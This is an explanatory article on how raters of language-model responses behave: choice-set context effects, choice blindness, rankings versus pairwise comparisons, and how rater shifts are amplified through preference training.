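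## What is known about raters of language-model responses?

No published experiment appears to have asked people to judge the same two language-model responses with and without a third on the screen. Eickhoff's study of search results comes closest, but its workers ranked documents by relevance and always saw three of them. In *Does a Hosted Decision Model Respect Irrelevant Alternatives?*, Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju (2026) ran such a test on an AI model and suggest a comparison with people as future work. The evidence about human raters is therefore indirect and comes from datasets in which people judged several responses at once and from studies of how stable such judgments are.

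### Do any two responses appear in more than one set?

To find out whether response C changes how people order responses A and B, a researcher needs judgments of A and B from sets with and without C. Asking many people to judge all three together shows how much they disagree, but it can't show the effect of C because C is always present.

*OpenAssistant Conversations* (Köpf, Kilcher and colleagues, 2023) describes a project in which more than 13,500 volunteers wrote and judged conversations in 35 languages. Volunteers played both the user and the assistant, so people wrote most of the replies. Other volunteers then ranked two or more replies to the same message. The platform assigned writing and ranking tasks while a conversation was still growing, so two volunteers may have ranked different selections of replies to one message. But the dataset gives each reply a single rank, which the team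 computed by merging several people's rankings with a voting rule. Checking whether two replies changed places from one set to another would require the separate rankings and a record of the replies in each.

Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,500 people born in 75 countries for *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, which is about contested and value-laden topics. Each participant wrote an opening message, saw replies from up to four language models, and rated each reply by moving a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The computer recorded a score from 1 to 100 but did not display it. The conversation then continued with the highest-scoring model, which gave two replies at every later turn. Because participants wrote their own messages, different participants would rarely see the same pair of replies.

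The same two models did, however, appear together many times alongside different models. PRISM covers 21 models and 8,011 conversations, so an average pair shared at most about 230 opening turns. A researcher could check whether one model outscores another more often when a weak model is also shown. This would be a rough test, since each conversation involves different texts on a different topic, and shifts in opposite directions could cancel out across conversations. Kirk and colleagues also told the models to write no more than 50 words, partly so that length would not distort people's preferences. That limit leaves little room for contrasts in length, which Brendl and colleagues' theory suggests would have the strongest effect.

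Community Alignment, the Meta dataset in which annotators picked the best of four responses, has the most repeated judgments. At least ten people judged each of 2,582 prompts. Zhang and colleagues describe these as prompt-response sets, which implies that everyone who judged a prompt saw the same four responses. At later turns annotators wrote their own prompts, so the response sets were new each time.

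| Dataset | What a rater sees at once | What the rater reports | Does the same pair appear in different sets? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAssistant | Two or more replies, mostly by people | A ranking | Possibly, but merged ranks hide it |
| PRISM, opening turn | Up to four replies from different models | A score for each | Rarely |
| Community Alignment | Four responses | The best one | Apparently not |

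Before building the dataset, Zhang and colleagues ran a larger survey with the same limitation. They recruited 15,000 people in five countries and showed each person 20 of 60 prompts, for an average of 5,000 choices per prompt. Each prompt came with four fixed responses. Two took opposite sides on some value, such as tradition versus social change, one struck a balance between them, and one was a Llama model's ordinary answer. In every country, people's average positions clustered around the balanced response. Many people may hold moderate views, or choose one side on some prompts and the other on others. A compromise effect would also favour a response between two extremes. The survey can't distinguish between these explanations because nobody saw the balanced response without both extremes.

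The survey's main analysis also excluded every case in which someone chose the ordinary Llama answer. The remaining choices show what people would have chosen from the other three responses only if those who picked the Llama answer would otherwise have divided in the same way as everyone else, which is the assumption behind IIA. Zhang and colleagues also report the results with the Llama choices included.

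### Responses that raters never see

Zhang and colleagues found that the mix of responses raters choose from limits which preferences a model can learn. Four ordinary responses from one model seldom include any that lean towards traditional or survival values. To find out how much this matters, the team collected responses to PRISM's prompts in three ways: sampling one Llama model repeatedly, reusing PRISM's original responses from 21 models, and telling one Llama model to write four responses that "represent diverse values".

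OpenAI's GPT-4o was the rater, and it picked whichever of two responses was closer to a given value. The team trained language models on these choices, and GPT-4o then compared each trained model's answers with those of the same model before training. The table shows how often GPT-4o judged the trained version of a small Llama model to be closer to the value. This model was trained first on the chosen responses and then with Direct Preference Optimization. A figure of 50% means that training made no difference.

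| Value the rater looked for | One model, sampled repeatedly | 21 models | One model asked for diverse values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secular and rational | 53% | 53% | 70% |
| Traditional | 49% | 56% | 81% |
| Self-expression | 68% | 63% | 96% |
| Survival | 51% | 62% | 81% |

Asking a single model for variety worked better than collecting responses from 21 models, because the 21 models tended to express similar values.

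This is a problem of coverage, not a context effect. The rater looked for the same value throughout and saw only two responses at a time, so no third response could have changed how it judged them. Training on ordinary samples had little effect because they contained few clear examples of the value. In the wine stain example, suppose all four answers fill a page. A rater who wants three sentences has to pick a long answer, so the reward model learns little about brevity. The rater may still order any two of those long answers the same way in every set. In a context effect, the rater's preference between two displayed responses changes depending on which other responses are shown with them.

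Improving coverage could make context effects worse, because a deliberately varied set contains more extreme responses. In the house-ranking experiment by Dumbalska and colleagues, the position of a third option changed how people ordered the other two. Zhang and colleagues did not test whether people judge the same two responses differently in varied and ordinary sets, so the size of this trade-off is unknown.

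### Preferences formed during the task

The set of responses shown can influence raters more when they have not already made up their minds. Most raters have not thought about the responses before seeing them, and research from 2026 suggests that their preferences can be weak.

Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, tested raters with a method from psychology called *choice blindness*, in which an experimenter secretly swaps a person's choice for the option they rejected. Fifty online workers each compared 20 pairs of chatbot responses. After 10 of the comparisons, workers saw a single response on a new page, were told that they had chosen it as the better one, and were asked to explain why. On four of those 10 pages, the response was the one the worker had rejected.

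The workers failed to report 91% of these 200 swaps, and 39 of the 50 missed all four of theirs. One worker had chosen an explanation of how the planet Venus came to be associated with Lucifer. The page then showed the other answer, which described Lucifer as a planet, and the worker praised it for being specific and accurate.

Wu counted a swap as noticed only if the worker explicitly objected that this was not the chosen response. The explanations themselves suggest that more people remembered something:

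| What the worker wrote | Share of swaps |
|---|---|
| Objected that this was not the chosen response | 9% |
| Gave reasons that fitted the response actually chosen | 34.5% |
| Gave reasons that fitted the swapped response | 21% |
| Gave reasons too vague to match either | 35.5% |

In about a third of cases, workers defended their original choice without mentioning that the page showed a different one. The clearest evidence that preferences were loosely held is the 21% of cases in which workers gave reasons for a response they had just rejected. If a rater can argue for either response, adding a third might be enough to change which of the two they prefer.

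Wu's experiment doesn't show that raters' choices depend on the set of responses shown. Wu swapped each choice after recording it, and the workers always chose between two responses. Someone who overlooks a swap could still make the same choice whatever the set. The 91% figure also doesn't mean that most preference labels are wrong, since an ordinary annotation platform records the original choice and never swaps it.

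Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that developers should check whether people have preferences at all before deciding how to combine their judgments. They distinguish between *non-attitudes*, which are answers from people who have no real opinion, and *constructed preferences*, which people form on the spot based on whatever seems important.

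Ghafouri and colleagues found 44 cases in PRISM in which one person rated identical replies to identical messages at least 15 points apart. One participant rated the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" at 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. Another rated a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model at 87 and then at 54, perhaps because it seemed balanced at one time and evasive at another. They classified 57% of the cases as non-attitudes and 32% as constructed preferences, and attributed most of the rest to confusion or careless reading.

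The scores might also differ because of the other replies on the screen. A plain greeting might look perfect next to three clumsy ones but dull next to a warmer one. PRISM records which replies appeared together, so a researcher could check this. But the team selected these 44 cases because the scores differed, so a researcher couldn't use them to measure how often people give a reply the same score in two different sets.

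The paper's other dataset, PluriHarms, contains ratings of how harmful prompts are, from 0 to 100. Ghafouri and colleagues compared the scores each person gave to prompts with the same meaning but different wording. The scores differed by more than 30 points in 16.7% of these comparisons. One person gave 100 to a request for steps to override a nuclear reactor's safety controls and 0 to a reworded version.

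Less consistent raters also tended to rate prompts as less harmful. Removing them changed the majority's verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts, so inconsistency doesn't always average out as random noise would. This matters for choice sets because a context effect would also push judgments in one direction. But the result is about differences between people who rated prompts, and doesn't show that changing the choice set would shift anyone's preference between two responses.

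Inconsistent raters can still satisfy pairwise invariance, as long as their changes of mind don't depend on the choice set. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, some people reversed a preference after three days, though they saw the same two responses, and no others, both times. So a rater who reverses a preference when the set changes may not be reacting to the change.

Ghafouri and colleagues accept that some variation between contexts is harmless. In their view, an annotator who chooses A over B in 75% of contexts has a weak preference, and a developer can reasonably train on it. When the context is the set of responses shown, this works only if the developer's sets resemble the range of contexts that matter. If a developer always shows A and B beside a rambling answer, every rating comes from the same context, and the share of raters who prefer A could be well above or below 75%.

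Ghafouri and colleagues propose checking raters' consistency by repeating an item later, rewording it, changing the order of presentation, and asking about the same value through different items. A rater could pass all four checks and still be swayed by C, because none of them changes which other responses are on the screen. They also think that raters probably have stable preferences when one response is clearly better. By that reasoning, the hot-iron answer should come last in almost any set, while the other responses shown are more likely to affect a close comparison between a short correct answer and a full one.

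### Option-set effects in AI raters

Developers often use AI models instead of people as raters, and an AI model can judge the same options in many different sets at little cost. Rajput and colleagues used Jev, a commercial model that reads a text and a list of options and returns a probability for each option. They called it 299,463 times for less than $7. They preregistered the study, fixing their hypotheses and analysis before starting.

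Their main tasks were to match bank customers' messages to one of 77 purposes and to sort general requests into 150 categories. For each text, they took the correct label, A, and the wrong label that Jev rated most plausible, B. They added a third label, C, and measured the change in the *log-odds*, the natural logarithm of the ratio of A's probability to B's. Under IIA, the change should be zero.

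| Label added | Typical size of the change | Average change in A's favour |
|---|---|---|
| Topic from an unrelated field | 0.20–0.23 | +0.05 |
| Random label from the same list | 0.20–0.21 | +0.03 |
| Label similar to A | 0.26–0.31 | +0.01 |
| Label similar to B | 0.24–0.32 | +0.10 |
| Paraphrase of B | 0.43–0.52 | +0.36 |

If A and B started out equally likely, a change of 0.20 in A's favour would raise A's share of their combined probability from 50% to 55%, and a change of 0.52 would raise it to 63%. The typical sizes are larger than the averages because individual changes went in both directions and partly cancelled out in the averages. These figures cover only texts for which Jev gave A and B each a probability of at least 5%, and the typical sizes exclude random variation between identical calls.

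A label similar to B took probability from B, which is the similarity effect. The researchers found no attraction effect, which would have raised B's probability instead. But a label similar to B is not necessarily a worse version of B, as a classic decoy would be. They leave tests with clearly inferior options to future work.

Some of these changes could occur without any change in how Jev compares A with B. When the researchers added a paraphrase of B, A's probability barely moved, from 65.6% to 64.0%. Under Luce's rule, it would have fallen to about 49%. The two versions of B split the remaining probability, just as the cat lovers in Xu and colleagues' example split between "cat" and "feline". Splitting can't explain the effect of an unrelated topic, however. Jev gave such topics at most 0.1% of the probability, yet adding one still changed the odds between A and B. This result is the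 closest to a context effect, because Jev's comparison of the two labels seems to depend on what else is in the list.

The changes also grew with the number of options. Compared with a list of two, the typical change was 0.26 with four options, between 0.35 and 0.39 with eight, and 0.80 or more with 255. Adding one label had a modest practical effect: it changed Jev's top choice for 5 to 6% of the bank messages, or 15% if the label was a paraphrase of B, compared with 1% when the researchers repeated the same call.

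Asking a separate yes-or-no question about each option almost eliminated the effect. But picking the option with the strongest "yes" gave the right answer 8.7 percentage points less often than asking Jev to choose from the list.

The effect depended heavily on whether a model read the options together or scored them separately. Rajput and colleagues also tested Kev-4B, which scores each option separately, and its log-odds changed by only 0.01 to 0.03. The log-odds of a small Qwen model that read all the options in its prompt changed by 0.70 to 1.10, more than Jev's. An ordinary reward model also scores each response separately, so a developer who uses one as a rater should see almost no effect of this kind. A chatbot that reads four responses in one prompt could still show the effect.

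Earlier experiments tested directly for the attraction effect. *Instructed to Bias* (2023), which found cognitive biases in models trained to follow instructions, adapted Huber, Payne and Puto's original design for language models, adding a decoy brand. Valkanova and Yordanov (2024), in *Irrelevant Alternatives Bias Large Language Model Hiring Decisions*, asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to act as recruiters. Both models became more likely to choose one candidate over a rival when the options also included someone clearly worse than that candidate but not clearly worse than the rival. Warning the models about the effect did not remove it. So some AI raters show an attraction effect when the added option is a true decoy, though these models are now several generations old.

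Position also causes problems when a model ranks a whole list. Labroo, Sheth and colleagues (2026), in *Funny or Persuasive, but Not Both*, tried having GPT-4.1 rank five texts by qualities such as humour. Although they shuffled the texts, in early trials the model too often ranked the first one last, so they switched to comparing two texts at a time, in both orders. Position bias is separate from the effect of the choice set, but the two can interact. In Jev's case, a label similar to B shifted the odds by 0.10 when it came last and by 0.18 when it came first.

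### Can AI raters stand in for people?

The results for AI raters conflict with the best evidence about people. In Eickhoff's experiment, workers ranked an irrelevant document first much more often when the set also contained a document that resembled it. By contrast, Jev gave a wrong label less weight relative to the right one when a similar label was added to the list. The tasks differ in many ways, so these results don't prove that people and AI models react in opposite directions, but researchers can't assume that they react in the same direction.

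AI raters also differ from one another. In *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research*, Camuffo, Gambardella and colleagues (2026) asked six models, 20 times each, which of the same two business plans was more likely to succeed. Gemini 2.0 Flash chose the first plan every time, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose the second 85% of the time. If models' choices differ this much with two fixed options, adding a third could easily affect them differently too.

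Wu found another difference by testing 15 AI models on a version of the choice-blindness task. The models compared two responses, and Wu then calmly told them that they had preferred the other one. Nine of the 15 accepted this no more than 1.5% of the time, whereas people had let 91% of swaps pass. The models had an advantage because their earlier answer was still in the conversation. When Wu had them give only their choice, without reasons, DeepSeek-R1's acceptance rate rose from 1.5% to 51.7%. People who rank long responses have to rely on memory or scroll back, so what they remember of one response while reading the next may affect their rankings in a way that has no close counterpart in an AI model.

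The difference in tasks also makes these results harder to apply to human raters. Jev chose among short category names, one of which was correct, while human raters weigh several paragraphs of text and often have no correct answer. The experiment by Xu and colleagues did use chatbot responses, but GPT-4 played the raters, with preferences the researchers had specified.

When a developer's preference labels come from an AI model, that model's reactions matter more than people's. Rajput and colleagues' method would suit this case with few changes. The developer could show the model two responses, then the same two with a third, and repeat this across thousands of prompts.

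## How would ranking and pairwise collection differ?

A developer who worries that C might change how people order A and B can show A and B alone. This yields fewer comparisons for the same amount of reading. Each response in a pair is still seen in context, because a rater judges it against the other.

### How much does each format yield?

A ranking contains less information than its number of pairs suggests, because many of the pair labels follow from others. One *bit* is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. Nine responses have 362,880 possible orders, so a ranking of nine contains at most log₂(362,880) = 18.5 bits, although it yields 36 pair labels. A ranking of four yields six labels and contains at most 4.6 bits.

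Real rankings carry less information than these maximums. If every rater puts the hot-iron answer last, only six orderings of the wine stain answers remain, so a ranking carries at most 2.6 bits.

Suppose a rater has time to read 36 responses. The developer could spend that time in several ways:

| Format | Prompts covered | Pair labels | Maximum bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs | 18 | 18 | 18 |
| Best of four | 9 | 27 | 18 |
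| Best and worst of four | 9 | 45 | 32 |
| Ranking of four | 9 | 54 | 41 |
| Ranking of nine | 4 | 144 | 74 |

Rankings produce more labels and more bits of information, but pairs cover more prompts. *Llama 2* (2023) reports that Meta collected pairs mainly to make its prompts as varied as possible. A reward model has to score answers to prompts that were not in its training data, so a sixth label on an old prompt may improve it less than a first label on a new one.

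How much reading larger sets save also depends on how long the prompt is relative to the responses. *Llama 2* lists average lengths for several datasets in tokens (words or word fragments). In OpenAI's summarisation data, the prompt averages 336 tokens and each summary 35, so going from two summaries to four adds only 17% to the reading and yields six pairwise labels instead of one. In Meta's own chat data, a prompt averages 31 tokens and a response 234, so going from two responses to four adds 94%. (This leaves out earlier turns of the conversation, which the annotator had presumably already read.) Having raters read the prompt only once was a good reason to show four summaries together in 2019, but it is a much weaker reason to show four chatbot answers.

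### Time and agreement

Most timing studies compare pairwise choices with scoring single items, rather than with ranking. In *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), 51 lawyers assessed AI-written legal work. They took a median of 1.92 minutes to choose between two documents and 4.73 minutes to score one against a detailed list of criteria. But the lawyers compared three documents in all three possible pairs, so they read each one twice. Choosing between two unfamiliar documents would probably take longer.

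In *To Rate or Not To Rate* (2021), people who compared videos of computer-generated gestures finished each page about six seconds sooner than people who rated them. Comparing may save less time on quick tasks. *Modeling Image-Caption Rating from Comparative Judgments* (2026) found no significant difference in time between comparing and rating short captions, though only eight people took part.

People also tend to agree more when they compare outputs than when they rate them. For the gesture videos, reliability between raters was 0.77 with pairs and 0.62 with ratings, where 1 would be perfect. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026) had 15 experts judge 150 Chinese paintings both ways, and agreement was 0.795 with pairs and 0.697 with ratings. The experts made 45,900 pairwise judgments and 3,750 ratings, but agreement was still higher with pairs when the team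 equalised the numbers.

In *Enhancing Human Evaluation in Machine Translation with Comparative Judgment* (Song, Riley and colleagues, 2025), professional translators either marked the errors in one translation at a time or chose the better of two. Choosing between two cost about a third less, but agreement rose only slightly, from 0.218 to 0.238 for Chinese to English and from 0.235 to 0.240 for English to German.

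None of these studies timed people ranking a whole list. The nearest evidence comes from *Decreasing Annotation Burden of Pairwise Comparisons with Human-in-the-Loop Sorting* (2022), in which a computer sorted 50 medical images by showing annotators one pair at a time and skipping pairs whose order it could infer. Sorting took 206 comparisons for one annotator and 211 for another, instead of the 1,225 needed to compare every pair. An expert spent 2.6 times as long on each comparison when sorting as when comparing every pair, perhaps because sorting mostly compares similar images, but the expert's total time still fell from 25.1 minutes to 10.6.

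That saving would not carry over to a set of nine. Sorting nine items takes about 19 comparisons instead of 36, and if each took 2.6 times as long, sorting would be slower than judging every pair. Rereading long answers could change this calculation in either direction. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists speed as an advantage of rankings, because ordering five responses is faster than labelling all ten pairs. This is plausible, since labelling ten separate pairs means reading 20 responses, but a developer who collects pairs doesn't need to ask for all ten.

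### A ranking cannot contain a cycle

A rater who judges pairs of responses separately may prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. A rater who ranks all three can't report this cycle, because a ranking has to put one of them first. Rankings can therefore look more consistent than the rater's preferences are.

The difference is large even for small sets. A rater who answered at random could still produce a ranking without cycles every time. If the same rater judged each pair separately, the three pairs from three responses would form a cycle 25% of the time, and the six pairs from four responses would contain at least one cycle 62.5% of the time. The 36 pairs from nine responses would fit a ranking only about five times in a million.

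Cycles don't prove that someone's values are circular. Take the earlier weights of 4 for A, 3 for B and 2 for C, and let a rater judge the three pairs separately under the Bradley–Terry model. The chance of A beating B, B beating C and C beating A is

4/7 × 3/5 × 2/6 = 0.114

The opposite cycle is equally likely, so 23% of such raters would produce one of the two, even though on average A is better than B and B is better than C.

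Forcing an order can be useful if it makes the rater notice and correct a mistake, but it also hides real conflicts between preferences. A rater might prefer A to B for brevity, B to C for completeness, and C to A for its friendlier tone. If a developer trains on those three separate choices, the Bradley–Terry model gives all three responses the same score, which is correct because none is clearly better. If the rater has to rank the responses instead, all three pairwise labels agree with whichever order the rater settled on. With many raters, such arbitrary orders would partly cancel out, but InstructGPT's developers usually had only one ranking per prompt, so this couldn't happen within a prompt.

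### Are lower ranks less reliable?

Economists and marketing researchers have analysed rankings for decades, mostly from surveys about products, travel and public services. Their standard model, the rank-ordered or exploded logit, is the Plackett–Luce model under another name, as the manual for the statistics program Stata explains. In 1982, Chapman and Staelin described how to use it to get more information from each respondent than a first choice alone.

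If the model is right, adding lower ranks should make the estimates more precise without changing them systematically. But several studies since Chapman and Staelin's have found that the estimates often do change, according to Yan and Yoo (2014) in *The seeming unreliability of rank-ordered data as a consequence of model misspecification*. Yan and Yoo report that Hausman and Ruud (1987), in *Specifying and testing econometric models for rank-ordered data*, observed that the estimates often shrink steadily with each added rank, as if people were less certain about the options they liked less. Ben-Akiva and colleagues went further in 1992, with a model that allowed for people changing how they decide as they move down the list.

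Noise and changing criteria would affect a reward model differently. Suppose attentive raters would put C above D 80% of the time, but half of the raters have stopped paying attention by the time they reach these two and order them at random. C then wins only 65% of the time, and the fitted gap between their scores falls from 1.39 to 0.62, but C still scores higher. If raters instead choose the most accurate answer first and then sort the rest by how pleasant they are to read, the reward model could learn the wrong order for the rest.

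Splitting a ranking into all its pairs gives these later decisions a lot of weight. In a ranking of nine responses, 28 of the 36 pairs don't include the top response, and 15 don't include any of the top three.

Yan and Yoo explain how estimates can shrink when lower ranks are included, even if people aren't tired or inconsistent. They imagined respondents whose impressions of three options vary according to a normal distribution, and who always rank the options faithfully by those impressions. The exploded logit scored the best option 2.33 points above the worst when fitted to first choices alone, but only 1.97 points above when fitted to full rankings. The estimates shrank because the model assumes a different distribution, so shrinking estimates alone can't show that lower ranks are unreliable.

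The two explanations call for opposite remedies. *Testing the stability of utility parameters* (Giergiczny, Dekker and colleagues, 2017) reports that Chapman and Staelin, and Hausman and Ruud, advised using only the first few ranks. That makes sense if people tire. But if impressions follow a bell curve, discarding the lower pairs introduces an error, because only the full set of pairs is consistent in that case. A developer would need to know whether raters become less reliable further down the ranking before deciding which pairs to drop.

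### Asking only for the best and the worst

*Best–worst scaling* asks people to name the best and worst options in a set. Its supporters argue that extremes are easier to identify than middling options. With four responses, the two answers determine the order within five of the six pairs, leaving only the order of the middle two unknown. With nine responses, they determine 15 of 36. A developer who wants the full order can remove the two chosen responses and ask again about the rest.

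The comparisons missing from best-and-worst reports matter for training. Suppose raters rank responses A, B, C and D by the Plackett–Luce model, with the earlier weights of 4, 3, 2 and 1, but report only the best and the worst. B should beat C 60% of the time. If the developer counts the pairs that these reports imply, B wins 61% of its comparisons with C, because the reports leave out every case where both are in the middle. The error is small here, and analysts can avoid it with a model built for the format. The *MaxDiff* model assumes that the rater chooses the best and worst together, and gives higher probability to pairs with a larger difference in value.

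Evidence on whether best–worst scaling helps is mixed. Giergiczny and colleagues had the same respondents build rankings in two ways, by repeatedly naming the best option and by alternating between best and worst, and the resulting orders were very similar. However, in three datasets, the values they inferred from best–worst answers changed from one stage of the task to the next. Chapman and Staelin's successors had found the same problem with ordinary rankings, so best–worst scaling did not solve it.

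In *Two for the price of one*, Huls, Lancsar and colleagues randomly assigned people to rank options, name the best and second best, or name the best and worst. People who ranked reported the least difficulty and liked their format most. All three formats gave more efficient estimates than first choices alone, but first and second choices reflected different preferences. The team recommended asking only for the best option. For researchers who want more than that, they preferred ranking or naming the best and second best to naming the best and worst.

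Best–worst scaling doesn't remove context effects either, since the rater still sees the whole set.

### A pair is a choice set too

Psychologists distinguish *joint evaluation*, in which people see options side by side, from *separate evaluation*, in which they see one at a time. In a 1996 experiment, Christopher Hsee asked people what they would pay for a second-hand music dictionary. One dictionary was like new, and the other had twice as many entries but a torn cover. People who saw only one dictionary offered more for the undamaged one, while people who saw both offered more for the one with more entries. Without a second dictionary for comparison, the number of entries is harder to judge than a torn cover.

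Missing steps in a response may work like missing entries. A reader who sees only C, the rambling answer about the wine stain, may not notice that it leaves out a step, but the omission is obvious next to B. Song and colleagues found a similar effect when translators marked errors. When two Chinese–English translations contained the same error, translators who saw them separately marked it in the same place in both 27% of the time. When translators marked translations side by side, the figure was 67% for pairs shown together and 47% for pairs they hadn't seen together, so comparing may have made them more attentive in general.

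Joint evaluation is therefore often better at exposing mistakes. But people who use a chatbot usually see one answer at a time, so a difference in tone or length that decides a comparison may hardly matter to them. In *JudgmentBench*, lawyers preferred the document that the researchers had designed to be better in 67% of comparisons. Yang and colleagues then repeated 300 comparisons with a new version of the weaker document that reversed which of the two was longer. They estimated that about two thirds of the lawyers' original preference above chance was associated with length. This estimate assumes that being longer helps the better document as much as being shorter hurts it, and longer legal work may in fact be more thorough.

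Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023), in *Peering Through Preferences*, tested both kinds of evaluation on chatbot responses. People rated single responses from 1 to 7 and, independently, chose between pairs of the same responses or called them equal. The researchers converted the ratings into preferences and compared the two sets of results:

| Ratings compared with pairwise choices | Share of 500 comparisons |
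|---|---|
| Same result | 40.6% |
| A tie in one format and a preference in the other | 45.0% |
| Opposite preferences | 14.2% |

Bansal and colleagues emphasise that the formats disagreed about 60% of the time, but most of these disagreements involved a tie. The rest may be mostly ordinary disagreement between people. The team also measured how well one person's pairwise choices matched the majority of three others, giving half credit if only one side called a tie, and found 62.7% agreement. Scoring the table the same way gives 63.1%, so ratings matched pairwise choices about as well as one person's choices matched other people's.

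Their test of trained models gives more reason for concern. They trained one reward model on GPT-3.5's ratings and another on its pairwise choices, then used each to pick the best of 64 responses from a small language model. People judged the selected responses against those of an older OpenAI model. When people compared responses directly, the reward model trained on ratings raised the win rate by 5.3 percentage points, and the one trained on choices raised it by 11.2. When people rated each response separately, the gains were 5.0 and 4.3 points. With 553 prompts, the difference between those last two gains is too small to show which reward model was better, but the clear lead of the model trained on choices disappeared under separate ratings.

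Even the order of two responses might matter. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) found that annotators preferred the second response in 41.6% of tasks and the first in 36.5%. This could be because people favour what they read last or because stronger models wrote more of the second responses, and the data can't separate these explanations. The same annotators had also scored each response for helpfulness, and the second response scored higher in 39.3% of tasks and the first in 33.9%. NVIDIA's later HelpSteer3 data showed no noticeable preference for either position.

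These annotators' scores matched their choices far better than in the study by Bansal and colleagues, with a correlation of 0.90 between the difference in helpfulness scores and the preference. They saw both responses while scoring, so their scores were also joint evaluations. Comparing still added detail, because annotators consistently preferred one response in 45.5% of the pairs with equal helpfulness scores.

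### Choosing what to compare with

The other response in a pair also affects how much a developer can learn. Many automated tests of language models save money by comparing every model with one fixed opponent. In *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection*, Don-Yehiya, Yehudai and colleagues (2026) had AI judges compare 22 models on 750 prompts, and checked how closely the ranking from each fixed opponent matched the ranking from all pairs. With DeepSeek-V3 as judge, the correlation was 0.96 when the opponent was Gemma 3 27B, a middling model, and 0.82 when it was o3, the strongest.

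The strongest model was a poor opponent because it beat all the others on about 500 of the 750 prompts, and a developer couldn't tell from those defeats which of the losers was better. The weakest models were also poor opponents, because the others beat them. In the wine stain example, A and B would both beat the hot-iron answer, so the developer couldn't tell from those wins whether A or B was better.

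This information can be lost even when judgments stay the same. Don-Yehiya and colleagues also cite studies in which AI judges' pairwise verdicts formed cycles. If a judge prefers A to the fixed opponent and the opponent to B, but B to A, adding more prompts won't necessarily make the results agree with a direct comparison. In pairwise collection, raters see only two responses at a time, but if a developer infers the order of A and B from their results against a third response, that order still depends on which third response is used.

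### Why developers choose pairs

Several of the reasons developers give for collecting pairs are arguments against scoring single responses. *Chatbot Arena* (2024), which describes a public website where people vote between two anonymous models, explains that a consistent scoring standard is hard to set for so many users. *TaP* (2025), a method for generating preference data with AI annotators, uses pairs because they give more precise labels than independent scores, despite the higher cost. A ranking would also avoid the need for a common scale, so neither argument favours pairs over rankings.

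The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) says pairs remain common because they are simple and fit naturally into models of choice. Simplicity is an advantage, but rankings also fit naturally into a model of choice, Plackett–Luce. Of these reasons, only Meta's wish for more varied prompts clearly favours pairs over larger sets.

A single ranking shows the order of the responses, but not how much better one is than another. Many rankings can reveal the size of a gap, but so can many pairwise comparisons. The Plackett–Luce model doesn't provide an absolute scale either, since its scores, like Bradley–Terry scores, have no fixed zero point. Supporters of rankings also sometimes overstate what they offer. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI*, for example, claims that rankings capture the size of gaps and teach the reward model an absolute scale.

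The better argument for rankings is that they provide more information for each response a person reads. Developers can narrow that gap by choosing pairs more carefully. *Maximizing the efficiency of human feedback in AI alignment* (2025) reports that, on a tight budget, Swiss InfoGain obtained more information from each human preference by selecting which pairs to show. Developers also don't need to collect comparisons for every pair. Zhao and colleagues collected them for half of the possible pairs of paintings in each category, and estimated that the resulting order would have a correlation of 0.986 with the order from all pairs.

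## How much of a shift would reach the trained model, and what could correct it?

No published study appears to have traced a context effect from raters' judgments to a trained model. However, the mathematics of training shows how a small shift could grow, and the following example illustrates this with assumed figures.

Suppose raters who see only A, the short answer about the wine stain, and B, the full one, split evenly. Adding a weaker version of either answer raises the better version's chance of ranking above the other by 8 percentage points. For A, the weaker version might be a short answer that leaves out a step. For B, it might be the rambling C. Among the choice sets that contain both A and B, 60% include a weaker A, 10% include a weaker B, and 30% include neither. A then ranks above B in

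0.6 × 58% + 0.1 × 42% + 0.3 × 50% = 54%

of rankings. A reward model that reproduces this figure scores A higher than B by ln(0.54/0.46) = 0.16.

In the last stage of training, a number called β sets the strength of the penalty for departing from the starting model. In the model that best balances reward and penalty,

new probability ∝ old probability × e^(score / β)

Here β stays fixed, unlike in the proof by Xu and colleagues. With β at 0.1, training multiplies the odds of producing A rather than B by e^(0.16/0.1), or about five. This factor is the raters' odds of preferring A to B, 54/46, raised to the tenth power.

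| Penalty strength, β | Odds of A over B multiplied by | A's share, if the model began by writing A and B equally often |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.2 | 54% |
| 0.5 | 1.4 | 58% |
| 0.2 | 2.2 | 69% |
| 0.1 | 5.0 | 83% |
| 0.05 | 25 | 96% |

Leaving out the reward model makes no difference to this result, because Xu and colleagues prove that Direct Preference Optimization has the same optimum.

Training amplifies real preferences in the same way, so a context effect matters most when the real preference is weak. If 60% of raters truly preferred A, training would multiply A's odds by 58. A shift of 4 points towards B would reduce the multiplier to 11, but the model would still move towards A. If 52% truly preferred B, a shift of 4 points towards A would make training roughly double A's odds, even though fewer raters truly preferred it.

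The 8-point effect may be an overestimate. Dumbalska and colleagues found context effects of about 3 to 5 points in their house-ranking experiment. With a 4-point effect and the same choice sets, A would rank above B 52% of the time, and its odds would rise 2.2-fold. Developers may also stop training before the model reaches the optimum.

The shift also has to follow a pattern that the reward model can learn. When each prompt has only one ranking, as most of InstructGPT's did, the data can't show a 54% share for a particular A and B, so the reward model has to learn the pattern from many prompts, for example that short answers tend to beat full ones. If weaker short answers accompany good ones on only a few unrelated prompts, the reward model may never learn a general preference for brevity.

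### When shifts cancel

If raters are evenly split between A and B, and weaker versions of each are equally common, A ranks above B in 50% of rankings and the score gap is zero. The effects of the weaker versions also nearly cancel when raters aren't evenly split. If 80% prefer A, equal and opposite effects leave A above B in an average of 79.5% of rankings.

Shifts in how raters rank A and B tend to cancel out when the other responses shown are unrelated to A and B, but they persist when the sampling method favours one kind of accompanying response.

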